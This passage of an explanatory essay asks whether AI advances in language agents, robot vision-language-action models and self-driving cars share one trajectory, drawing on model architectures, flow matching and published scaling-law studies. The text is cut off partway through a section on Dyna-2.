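# Whether progress in AI perception, reasoning and planning is one trajectory toward general intelligence

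## What the question asks and the systems it concerns

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, move robot arms and drive cars, and they do all three far better than they did five years ago. Researchers disagree about whether this is one advance or several. Some think perception, reasoning and planning improve together as a single process leading toward general intelligence, which roughly means a machine able to do most of what people can do. Others think each field has its own obstacles and advances at its own pace. The answer matters for forecasting because it determines whether a result in mathematics is evidence about progress in household robots.

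Two tests of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, one in mathematics and one in driving, illustrate the question. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a foundation that tests AI on research mathematics, gave the model ten problems from fields as different as topology and statistics. Given 24 hours and no human input, it solved seven, at a cost of $36. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler gave it control of the steering, accelerator and brakes of a Toyota Corolla on a short course of traffic cones. Its first attempt ended 49% of the way round. It finished on the second, covering 134.7 metres in 5 minutes 22 seconds, or about 1.5 km/h, which is less than a third of walking speed.

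Both results are less clear-cut than they look side by side. The ten mathematics problems all had known solutions of at most 12 pages. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AIs on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them, and the other four AIs resolved none. The car took one command at a time, which would slow down a human driver too.

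### One task, from camera image to movement

A robot that clears a table after dinner needs perception, reasoning and planning. Perception turns raw sensor data into an estimate of what is there, such as a plate half a metre away with a fork on it. Reasoning draws conclusions that the image doesn't show directly, for example that a half-full glass will spill if it tips, or that dirty plates belong in the sink rather than the cupboard. Planning puts actions into an order that reaches the goal, at scales ranging from "glasses before plates" down to the gripper's path around the water jug. Control then produces the signals that make the motors follow that path.

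A working robot does much the same. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls a robot with two arms on a wheeled base and puts dishes in the sink in homes absent from its training data. The model receives images from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and a command such as "place the dishes in the sink". It first writes out the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". Then it produces a short sequence of target positions for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels, at 50 per second, and simple controllers push each motor toward its target. No separate program plans the path or checks for collisions. The cycle then repeats with new camera images.

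Black and colleagues write this as a product of two probabilities. In words:

P(movement, subtask | observation, command) = P(subtask | observation, command) × P(movement | observation, subtask)

The last factor does not include the original command. Once the model has written "pick up the plate", its movements depend only on that phrase and on what the cameras and joint sensors register. Although one network both chooses the subtask and controls the movements, it can therefore carry out a wrong subtask flawlessly, or choose the right one and drop the plate.

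### Language agents, robots and self-driving cars

A language agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running code or clicking a button, and reads the result before choosing the next. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford HAI, the best accuracy on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, has risen from roughly 12% to 66.3%, which is within six percentage points of human performance.

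Most of the robots relevant here run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers make one by taking a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and usually outputs text, and training it further to output robot movements. π0.5 is a VLA. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents its successor as a generalist model, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reports better dexterity and reliability for Google DeepMind's latest VLA. For robots in general, Stanford HAI reports a success rate of only 12% on household tasks.

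Self-driving cars have gone furthest into daily use. Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week across five US cities in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, mostly in good weather and with people off-site who can take over. Some analysts group cars and robots as "physical AI", a term that VerWey's Georgetown University primer *Physical AI* (2026) applies to machines that perceive and act in the physical world. But the two pose different problems. A car has a handful of controls and must avoid hitting things, whereas the robot in the π0.5 experiments has to handle objects while controlling 18 or 19 quantities at once.

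The three figures above measure different things (a percentage of computer tasks, a percentage of chores and a count of taxi rides), so they cannot be used to rank the systems.

### The machinery they run on

All of these systems rely on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the outputs move closer to the desired ones. In robotics and driving, a policy is the network that turns observations into the next action.

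Modern networks process data as tokens, which are small units such as a fragment of a word, a square patch of an image, or a number that encodes the position of a robot's arm. The usual design for processing tokens is the transformer, which Google invented in 2017. For each input, a transformer computes how much each token's representation should draw on the other tokens, and it uses the same arithmetic for text, images and movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, gives an example from RT-2, the Google model of July 2023 that introduced the term VLA. RT-2 took in a camera image and a question about what the robot should do, and it produced eight numbers, seven of which set the position, angle and opening of the gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the process repeated, perhaps dozens of times for a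 single task.

Training usually starts with pretraining, a long stage on broad data in which the network most often learns to predict the next token. Later stages fit the model to a purpose. In imitation learning, developers train it to reproduce what a human demonstrator did in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model's parameters according to how its attempts score, so nobody has to supply the right answer in advance. Mathematics and code suit reinforcement learning well because a computer can often check the result. Robotics is harder because a person may have to clean up after a failed attempt.

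Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a transformer, a common approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations.

Researchers measure the results with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks are unreliable. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used ones that found between 2% and 42% of the questions in each were invalid. Test questions that leak into the training data also inflate scores.

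The difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests matters a great deal for any system that moves. In an open-loop test, researchers show the system a recording and compare its output with what the human did next. In a closed-loop test, the system's own actions change what it observes next. Suppose a driving network steers one degree too far to the right, putting the car 17 centimetres off its line after ten metres. In an open-loop test, this error barely affects the score, because the next image comes from the human's drive and shows the car back in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the next image shows the kerb a little nearer. Careful human drivers rarely recorded that view, so the network's next error may be larger.

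Imitation makes this worse through the copycat problem, which *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026) lists as one of two key challenges in training driving policies. A driver's next action nearly always resembles the last one, so a network can match the recordings well by repeating the previous action. A car that does this at a red light scores well until the light turns green, then fails to move.

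### From separate modules to networks trained end to end

For decades engineers built the stages of such tasks as separate programs. In a self-driving car built this way, a perception module turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planning module picks a path that avoids them, and a control module converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. This division lets a team test each module alone and, after a near miss, find out which one failed. But it also loses information between modules. If the perception module passes on only "pedestrian, 12 metres, walking", the planning module cannot take into account that the pedestrian is staring at a phone.

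In end-to-end training, a single network turns sensor data into the car's path, and training adjusts all its parameters together to reduce errors in that path, including the parameters that process the images. KE:SAI's driving network works this way. It has 68 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3, uses only cameras, and trains in under a day on one machine with eight processors.

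Robotics went through the same change. Google's PaLM-E, from March 2023, wrote instructions in English, and a second, smaller model translated them into movements. For RT-2, as Lee recounts, the team removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to output the movements directly. The change is rarely complete. For example, π0.5 still writes down a subtask before it moves, and conventional controllers still drive its motors. Even a partial change complicates the question. Separate modules can clearly improve at different speeds, but when perception and planning share parameters and training data, it is much less clear what it would mean for one to improve faster than the other.

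### Five claims inside "one trajectory"

People who say AI is on one trajectory may mean any of five things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the fields share network designs, training methods and sometimes even the same pretrained model. Inspecting the systems can settle this. Evidence for the claim would be that the leading robots and cars contain transformers from language modelling, while evidence against it would be that the best driving systems use their own designs and learn only from driving data. Shared components alone would prove little, since lifts and dentists' drills both have electric motors, but nobody uses progress in one to forecast progress in the other.

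A stronger claim is that the fields follow the same scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. A typical one is error = a × C⁻ᵇ, where C is compute and a and b are constants. Curves of this shape in language, robotics and driving would support the claim in a loose sense. The strict sense also requires similar exponents, because b determines how much additional compute reduces the error. Ten times the compute cuts the error by 11% if b = 0.05 and by half if b = 0.3. The strict claim would also be weakened if a field's error on recordings kept falling while its closed-loop performance did not improve.

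Another claim is that models' scores on different tests rise and fall together. Researchers can check this by giving many models many tests and looking for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. The claim gains support if models that do better at mathematics also tend to do better at spatial puzzles and robot tasks, and loses support if the scores split into unrelated groups. Uneven performance by one model does not refute it. Stanford HAI contrasts the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%. The gap in level is striking, but it doesn't show whether models that are better at mathematics are also better at reading clocks, and the same limit applies to the contrast between proofs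 and traffic cones.

That the fields improve at similar speeds is a separate claim, and it is hard to test because it requires a common unit. Ten percentage points on a coding benchmark and ten on a household benchmark may represent different amounts of progress. Better measures are how long a field takes to halve its error rate or to double the length of the tasks its systems can finish. Doubling times within a narrow range would support the claim, which fails if one field doubles in months and another in years.

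Transfer, finally, is the claim that training or progress in one field causes better performance in another. Researchers can test it by training two versions of a system that differ only in whether they include the other field's data. Black and colleagues did this with π0.5. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other kinds of robot and captioned images from the web. Leaving out the other robots' data made the model significantly worse at chores. Leaving out the web data made no statistically significant difference on those chores, with ten trials per task, but it made the robot worse at picking out types of object that were not in its training data. The web result matters more for the larger question, because transfer from one robot to another is transfer within a field. If adding data from another field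 made no difference or worsened performance, that would count against the claim.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A translation program and a robot gripper could both use transformers and both halve their error rate every year, each trained only on its own data. They would share components and improve at the same speed, but there would be no transfer, because a better translator would not improve the gripper. If the gripper were then given a language model that can interpret the word "colander", it could fetch things it could not fetch before. That would be transfer, but the gripper's overall success rate might barely rise because wet dishes would still slip from its fingers.

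### The two views at their strongest

The single-trajectory view is that progress in perception, reasoning and planning is one process, so gains in one field predict gains in the others. The best argument for it is that vision, language and robotics used to have separate methods, and the same recipe of a large transformer with broad pretraining has since spread to all three. The favourite example is RT-2. Researchers told a robot running it to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photograph was on the counter. She appeared nowhere in the robot data, but the robot succeeded by using knowledge from the web.

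Lee calls this robotics' "GPT-3 moment" and describes the field as following a similar path to language models, but later. On this view, a lag between fields is expected and is not evidence against a common path. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came five years after GPT-3, and the same interval after RT-2 ends in mid-2028. VerWey adds an economic mechanism that could keep the fields advancing together. Better models make better robots, which attract investment, which pays for better hardware, which collects data that improves the models.

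According to the layered view, capable systems are assemblies of parts, each of which improves at its own pace and has its own bottleneck. A bottleneck is the part that limits the performance of the whole. For example, suppose a robot moves a plate in four steps. Recognising the plate, choosing it and reaching it each succeed 99% of the time, and gripping it succeeds 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, the robot moves a plate successfully 78% of the time and clears ten plates without a failure 8% of the time. Perfecting the first three steps would raise the ten-plate success rate only to 11%, while a grip that works 99% of the time would raise it to 67%.

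Hardware, data and time are all candidates for such bottlenecks. VerWey writes that batteries, motors and sensors evolve far more slowly than software, and that the core technologies of robotics have matured at different times. The web already held enormous quantities of text, whereas Google needed 13 robots, human operators and 17 months to record the roughly 130,000 demonstrations behind RT-2. A system can spend all day on a mathematical proof, but π0.5 must produce a new target position every 20 milliseconds. Moravec's paradox, the old observation that machines struggle most with what people find effortless, also supports the layered view. Defenders of that view can grant that the fields share a transformer, and even that knowledge transfers through it, while holding that the transformer is one layer among several.

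Suppose the next general-purpose model is much better at mathematics and code, but nobody improves the robots' hardware or records new demonstrations. Someone who holds the single-trajectory view would expect robots and cars built on the new model to improve too, perhaps after a delay, and by an amount that the gains in mathematics help to predict. Someone who holds the layered view would expect improvement only where the old model was the bottleneck.

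## Components that language agents, robots and self-driving cars share

A transformer takes in a list of vectors, which are fixed-length rows of numbers, and returns another list of vectors. To use one on a new kind of data, engineers need a way to turn the data into vectors and a way to turn the output vectors into something useful.

Inputs are easier to handle than outputs. A lookup table supplies a vector for each text token, and a second network, called an encoder, computes one for each patch of an image. A robot's joint angles only need to be multiplied by a matrix learned in training. All these vectors go into one list, so the transformer can relate a picture of a sink, the words "place the dishes in the sink" and the angle of the robot's elbow to one another.

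A language model needs almost no new output components to act as an agent, because code is text and the position of a mouse click can be written as text. The movement of a robot arm or a car consists of continuous quantities. Some developers write these as text too, and others attach a smaller network that outputs the numbers directly.

### Movements written as text

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), now mainly of historical interest, represented robot movements as text. It split the range of each quantity, such as how far the gripper moves left or right, into 256 equal bins and assigned a token to each bin. A movement became a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". In training, the vision-language model learned to give that string as the answer to a question about what the robot should do, so it needed no new parameters.

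The drawback was that RT-2 was slow, because a language model generates one token at a time and each token takes a full pass through the network. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran in the cloud rather than on the robot, and produced one to three movements per second. Web training let RT-2 pick out a rock as an improvised hammer, but Brohan and colleagues found that the model's physical skills did not go beyond those in the robot data.

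### How π0 turns noise into movement

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of π0.5, attached a smaller network instead. NVIDIA later used much the same design in its robot models.

The backbone is PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google with 3 billion parameters, and it takes in two or three camera images and a written command. The smaller network, the action expert, has 300 million parameters and takes in the robot's joint angles. It also draws on the backbone's internal vectors for the images and words, so the backbone doesn't have to describe the scene in a sentence first. The action expert outputs a "chunk" of 50 successive movements, which is one second of motion at the top rate of 50 per second.

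π0 trains its action expert with flow matching, a method that had already worked well for generating images and video. The network learns to turn random noise into a plausible movement in small steps, and different noise can lead to different movements. This helps when there are several good movements. If half the demonstrators reached round the left of a water jug and half round the right, a network trained simply to predict their movement would minimise its average error by going straight into the jug. With flow matching, the network can generate some movements to the left and some to the right.

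Each training example combines a real chunk of movements, A, with a chunk of random numbers of the same size, ε. The training program mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

M = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture M is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real movement. The network receives the mixture and has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the movement. Training minimises this quantity:

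L(θ) = E ‖v(M, τ, o; θ) − (A − ε)‖²

Here o is the observation (the images, the command and the joint angles), θ is the network's parameters, v is the network's output, and A − ε is the correct direction. The double bars and the square denote the sum of the squared differences between v and A − ε over every number in the chunk. E is the average over many demonstrations, draws of noise and values of τ. The π0 paper gives the correct direction as ε − A, but that sign doesn't fit the paper's procedure, which starts from noise at τ = 0 and adds the network's output at each step.

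If a chunk has only one number, the real movement is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.25, then the mixture is −0.1 and the correct output is 1.2. When the robot is running, there is no real movement to mix in, so the program starts from fresh noise and adds a tenth of the network's output ten times. If the output stays at 1.2, noise of −0.4 becomes 0.8 after the tenth step.

The backbone processes the images and the command only once per chunk, while the small action expert runs ten times. This helps explain why π0 can control a robot at 50 movements per second, compared with about five for a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2.

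### Robot models since π0

π0.5, from 2025, combines the two methods. Black and colleagues first trained it on movements written as tokens, because training is faster that way. They added the action expert in a second phase, because generating tokens one by one is too slow for real-time control.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model for humanoid robots that also joins a vision-language backbone to a flow-matching action network. The team found that the robot succeeded more often when the action network took its input from the backbone's 12th layer instead of its last. The last layers of a language model prepare the next word, so some of what they compute may be of little use for moving an arm.

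In April 2026 NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, a robot-control model with 3 billion parameters. Its backbone, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, uses the architecture of Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A 32-layer transformer turns the backbone's output and the robot's current state into movements.

GR00T 2, the newest model in the series, departs from this plan. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, announced it for NVIDIA on 9 November. It is a "world action model", in which one transformer predicts both the robot's movements and the camera images that will follow from them. According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, vision-language backbones learn to describe the world, but not to predict how it will change after the robot acts. World action models therefore start from a model trained on video. A video of a person threading a cable can serve as training data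 because it shows what happens next, even though it contains no robot commands. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, puts the training data at about 403,000 hours of human video and 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots.

If this approach becomes dominant, robots will still run on transformers, but they may share less with language agents and more with video generators. Some overlap with language agents would remain, since the latest version of NVIDIA's underlying Cosmos model also handles text.

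### What drives a Waymo car

Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* (2024) described a plan to combine the company's driving AI with the general knowledge of language and vision-language models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the resulting Waymo Foundation Model in more detail, and *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same three main parts.

The sensor-fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It outputs a list of objects and vectors that can carry details the list leaves out. The driving vision-language model uses camera images to deal with rare situations. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire ahead. Even if the lane beside it is clear, the model can signal the car to turn round or take another route. The encoder and the vision-language model both feed the world decoder, which predicts what other road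 users will do and generates a path for the car.

This design is a compromise between separate modules and a single end-to-end network. The parts exchange information as vectors, so training can adjust them all together. Other software can check the path against the list of objects.

Waymo says it trained the driving vision-language model "using Gemini", Google's general-purpose model. That could mean that the driving model started from Gemini's parameters, which would make them a shared component in the full sense, or only that Gemini helped produce its training data, which would be closer to learning from Gemini's output.

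Waymo's full-size models are too big to run on a vehicle in real time, so the company uses distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Students drive the cars, and Waymo puts their rate of serious-injury crashes at less than a tenth of human drivers'. Other students run the simulator, in which the driving model practises, and the critic, which looks for mistakes in its driving.

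The Waymo World Model also doesn't run in the cars as they drive. Waymo introduced it in February 2026 to generate simulated scenes, and built it on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for producing interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo trained it further to produce matching lidar data, which ordinary video doesn't contain. General knowledge from video therefore reaches the cars indirectly, through the simulated scenes they practise in.

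EMMA, a research model, relies far more heavily on the general-purpose model. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini on driving logs and had it write the car's future path as text coordinates. This is RT-2's method applied to a car. They listed several obstacles to real-world use. EMMA could not combine its camera images with lidar or radar, it needed more computing power than conventional models, and testing it in closed loop required compute-intensive simulation of the cameras.

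EMMA could also write out its reasoning, for example that a pedestrian was looking toward the road and might cross. Producing the reasoning before the path rather than after it made no significant difference to quality, so any benefit from the reasoning probably came from training on it rather than from producing it before the path.

### Slow reasoning and fast control

Large models tend to reason better but take longer, and a moving machine often has to react quickly. A glass that slips off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. According to 易, one run of GPT-6 Astra in a robot test took 18.56 seconds, while the fast version of GR00T 2 needs about 0.124 seconds to predict a set of movements.

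Many developers therefore use a slow model to work out what to do and a fast one to produce the motion. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (2025), a review of the field, lists this as one of three main designs. The slow model is usually called System 2 and the fast one System 1, terms taken from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thinking.

In GR00T N1, the backbone runs 10 times a second and the action network issues 120 movements a second, so about a dozen movements depend on the same analysis of the camera images. π0.5 uses one network to choose both subtasks and movements, but it chooses subtasks less often. With GR00T 2, the slower part can be a separate program. Docca writes that AI agents can call GR00T 2 to run skills in sequence and recover from errors. In one test, a reasoning model planned and checked the work while the robot tried to assemble three kinds of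 toy, and the robot succeeded in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts with each kind.

Waymo uses the same labels for a different arrangement. Its fast part is the encoder that processes the sensor data, not a network that produces motion. The fast and slow parts run in parallel and both send their output to the decoder, so the car presumably doesn't have to wait for the vision-language model before it brakes.

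People on both sides can cite this division as support. If the slow part is a general-purpose model, the robot can use every improvement in language agents as soon as someone connects the new version. But connecting it doesn't improve the fast part.

### What the systems do not share

| | Language agents | Robots | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text, screenshots, program output | Camera images, a command, joint positions | Camera, lidar and radar data, the car's recent history |
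| Outputs | Text, including code and clicks | Targets for joints, grippers and wheels | A path for the car |
| Speed | Seconds or minutes per step | 50 movements a second in π0.5, 120 in GR00T N1 | Real time, on the car's own computer |
| Training data | Web text and images, code, problems with checkable answers | Demonstrations, human video, simulation | Human driving, driverless trips, simulation |
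| Check before acting | Varies with the surrounding software | No collision detection in π0.5 | A separate program that verifies each path |

Even among robots, data differ greatly. *GR00T N1* describes robot data as "data islands" because robots differ in their sensors, joints and methods of control. NVIDIA's models therefore use a separate small network for each type of robot to convert that robot's measurements and movements to and from a common form. NVIDIA recorded 402 demonstrations by remote control to teach GR00T N1.7 to put an apple on a plate with one humanoid (*GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1*, 2026). NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* calls seamless transfer between very different robot bodies an open challenge, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as "incredibly difficult".

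Some of the controllers are separate too. In NVIDIA's simulated apple task, GR00T N1.7 directs the humanoid's movements while a separate program keeps it balanced. NVIDIA advises developers to choose the balancing program before recording demonstrations, because the same motion would produce different training data with a different program.

### From shared parts to shared progress

It is largely true that language agents, robots and self-driving cars share components. Gemini comes closest to being common to all three. It runs language agents, Google DeepMind's robot models build on it, and Waymo used it in training. NVIDIA offers vision-language-action models for both humanoids and cars, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia expands open model families for agentic, physical and healthcare AI*. But KE:SAI's driving network has no language model, so sharing components is common but not necessary.

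Improving a shared component makes a robot or car better only if the improvement carries over to that system and the component was what limited its performance. Sharing an architecture with other systems doesn't guarantee either condition.

Many improvements in language models don't carry over to robots. A language model can get better at mathematics by growing larger or spending longer on each problem, but a controller that must respond quickly can do little of either. π0 uses PaliGemma partly because it is small enough for real-time control, and the backbone of GR00T N1.7 has only about 2 billion parameters. These robots share a design and a style of training with the leading language models, but they don't run those models.

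Step-by-step reasoning has made language models much better at mathematics and code, but Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recurrent-Depth VLA* that reasoning in words is poorly suited to continuous movement. They built a controller that passes its internal vectors through the same block of layers several times before it outputs a movement, without producing text in between. With one pass, the controller failed some tasks every time, but with four it succeeded at them more than 90% of the time. Computing for longer therefore helped robots too, but only after researchers had redesigned the network.

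The premise also requires that the shared component was limiting performance. In the π0.5 experiments, web data helped the model choose subtasks and recognise unfamiliar objects, but made no clear difference to its overall performance on chores. A better backbone might therefore do little for a robot whose main problem is gripping objects.

A common architecture makes it easier for one field to borrow methods from another, and this is the strongest reply from those who see a single trajectory. Flow matching moved from images to robot arms within a few years, and Waymo notes that its use of distillation mirrors trends elsewhere in AI. But someone still has to adapt each method and collect the data to train it. A gain in one field therefore makes a gain in another easier, but doesn't show when it will come or how large it will be.

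Between GR00T N1.6 and N1.7, NVIDIA replaced the backbone with Cosmos-Reason2-2B and added more than 20,000 hours of human video to the training data. It reported gains of between 2% and 61% on four robot benchmarks, but these do not show how much the new backbone helped on its own. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, credits the improvement to both changes together. To separate their effects, researchers would have to keep the robot data and the action network fixed and change only the backbone.

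## Whether the same scaling laws hold in each field

A scaling law lets developers estimate how good a model will be before they pay to train it. Language-model developers have used such estimates since 2020, and companies that build robots and self-driving cars have since published curves of similar shape. Supporters of the single-trajectory view can point to these curves as signs of one underlying process. The strength of that evidence depends on what each company measured and what it had to add to reduce the error.

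### The two standard formulas

The first formula gives a model's loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces, as a function of the model's size and its data:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Researchers train many models and choose the constants E, A, B, α and β that best fit the results. A/Nᵅ is the part of the loss that comes from the model being too small, and B/Dᵝ is the part that comes from too little data. The larger α and β are, the faster these parts shrink as N and D grow. E would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every next word in a text or every turn a driver makes.

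If data are the limit, a larger model helps only up to a point, since the loss can't fall below E + B/Dᵝ. If compute is the limit, the developer has to choose between a larger model and more data, because compute is roughly proportional to N × D. The loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)), where C is the compute. With that split, the first formula reduces to the second:

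L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

Here a is a positive constant, b is a negative number that determines how fast the loss falls, and L∞ is the floor, which corresponds to E. Suppose the floor makes up half of a model's loss and b is −0.3. Ten times the compute then halves the rest of the loss, so the total falls by 25%. The next tenfold increase removes only another 12.5% of the original loss.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models followed a power law, a curve of the form aCᵇ where C is compute, over seven orders of magnitude. Henighan and colleagues found the same shape, plus a floor that the loss approaches, for images, video, images paired with text, and mathematics problems. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training text should each grow roughly with the square root of compute. These results cover pretraining but not the reinforcement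 learning that has since made language models much better at mathematics and code.

### Waymo's study of driving

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same formulas describe driving, using 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model received a simplified description of the previous five seconds, not camera images. The description covered the shape of the road, the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and people. From it, the model predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. It output a series of tokens, as a language model does, but each token stood for a small movement. The loss was cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the actual next token.

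The team trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute. Within each level, larger models trained on fewer examples. An intermediate size performed best at each level, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest had trained on too little driving data. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the best number of examples grew as compute to the power 0.44.

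With 100 times the compute, a developer should therefore use about 18 times the parameters and 7.6 times the driving examples. For a language model, Hoffmann's result gives a factor of roughly 10 for both. (The driving figures multiply to 138 instead of 100 because the team fitted the two exponents separately, and they add up to 1.07 instead of 1.) The exponents have uncertainties of 0.08 for model size and 0.06 for data, so the data exponent could be the same as for language, but even the lowest plausible exponent for model size gives about 13 times the parameters.

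The best driving model is also about 50 times smaller than the best language model trained with the same compute, so it needs far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is because models learn little from uneventful stretches such as going straight, which make up most driving, and because driving may depend less than language on stored knowledge. The small size helps Waymo because a car's own computer can run such a model without much delay.

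These exponents describe how to divide the compute, not how fast the loss falls. The best split is 10 and 10 whether α and β are both 0.3 or both 0.6, but ten times the compute removes 29% of the loss above the floor in the first case and 50% in the second. Driving and language could therefore have the same best split and still not meet the strict version of the claim, which requires similar values of b. Within Waymo's models, the loss fell at different rates for the company's car, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

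### From lower loss to better driving

To test whether a lower loss meant better driving, the Waymo team briefly trained the models further to follow a route, then ran them in 30-second simulations where some of the other road users reacted to the car. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or covered a much longer or much shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as pretraining compute rose, along a curve similar to the loss curve.

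This is some of the best evidence that scaling works for a machine that moves, because earlier studies had often found that models that scored better on recordings did not drive better in closed loop. Those studies compared models of different designs, whereas Waymo changed only the scale. Still, the failure count partly measures resemblance to a human driver, so a car could be counted as failing for safely going where the human had waited. Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their compute range, a little over two orders of magnitude, is too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop failures.

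Waymo's loss curve also departs from a pure power law. It bends on logarithmic axes, where a pure power law would be a straight line, and adding a floor below which the loss cannot fall fits the points much better. The team's leading explanations are too little data, overlap between training examples cut from the same recordings, and the simplified description of the scene, though traffic may also be unpredictable beyond that point. If the simplified description is the cause, that would fit the layered view, because no amount of compute spent on the prediction network can recover what the description leaves out.

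In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied a driving system that starts from camera images. They trained it on datasets of NVIDIA's own recordings, each twice the size of the last, from 16 to 8,192 hours, and tested it in regions absent from the training data. They compared two sizes of network. Once the datasets were large, additional data improved the larger network more than the smaller one at staying in lane, changing lanes and turning.

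Both networks processed the images with ResNet, which predates the transformer, so this kind of improvement doesn't require the architecture that language models use. The shape of the curve is therefore weaker evidence for a single trajectory than it first seems. Naumann and colleagues also cite theoretical work that traces scaling behaviour to properties of the data, which would explain why the same shape appears in fields that have little else in common.

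Hours of driving also differ in what they contain. Lane changes made up 3% of the NVIDIA data, or roughly 250 of the 8,192 hours. A developer who wants a model to change lanes better could double the dataset or look for more examples of lane changes.

### Generalist's robot models

The published curves for robots come largely from companies that also sell the robots or the models, and the results in this part are the developers' own. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Most of the company's measurements concern prediction error, meaning how far the model's next movement is from the one in the recording. After further training on a given job, such as sorting and hanging clothes, that error follows a formula with no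 floor:

L(D) = (K/D)ᵅ

D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and the constant K is the value of D at which the formula gives a loss of 1. The formula has no floor, so it implies that the error would approach zero with enough data. That may be harmless within the range Generalist tested, but it is riskier when the company uses the formula to predict performance with a billion sequences, because a floor of the kind Waymo found would show up only as the curve flattened.

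The company also ran tests on real robots. In blind comparisons, models with more pretraining succeeded more often on average after training on 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining the full pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

GEN-0 models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist notes that language models had shown this kind of stalling only at around 10 million parameters, and connects the difference to Moravec's paradox. Waymo found that driving needs smaller models than language does. The two findings don't contradict each other, since GEN-0 processes raw sensor data and Waymo's models received a tidy description of the scene. Still, they make it hard to argue that one scaling recipe fits all machines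 that move.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, and this time Generalist reported task success rates. GEN-1 averaged 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version without pretraining. These averages match the results the company gives separately for three jobs: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Each job required about an hour of robot data. All the pretraining data came from people wearing recording devices.

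The failure rate fell from 36% to 1% while the data roughly doubled, which is far steeper than any curve measured in language or driving. Generalist credits a mixture of more data, more compute, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods of running the model. For both reasons, these figures should not be read as points on a scaling curve. The company says its newest model, GEN-1.5, can learn a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration.

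### Dyna-2 and a million hours of human video

In August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) announced what it called the "first true scaling law in robotics", nine months after Generalist had announced one. Dyna's model, Dyna-2, is a world action model like GR00T 2. The company pretrained it on a million hours of first-person video of people doing things with their hands, with no robot data.

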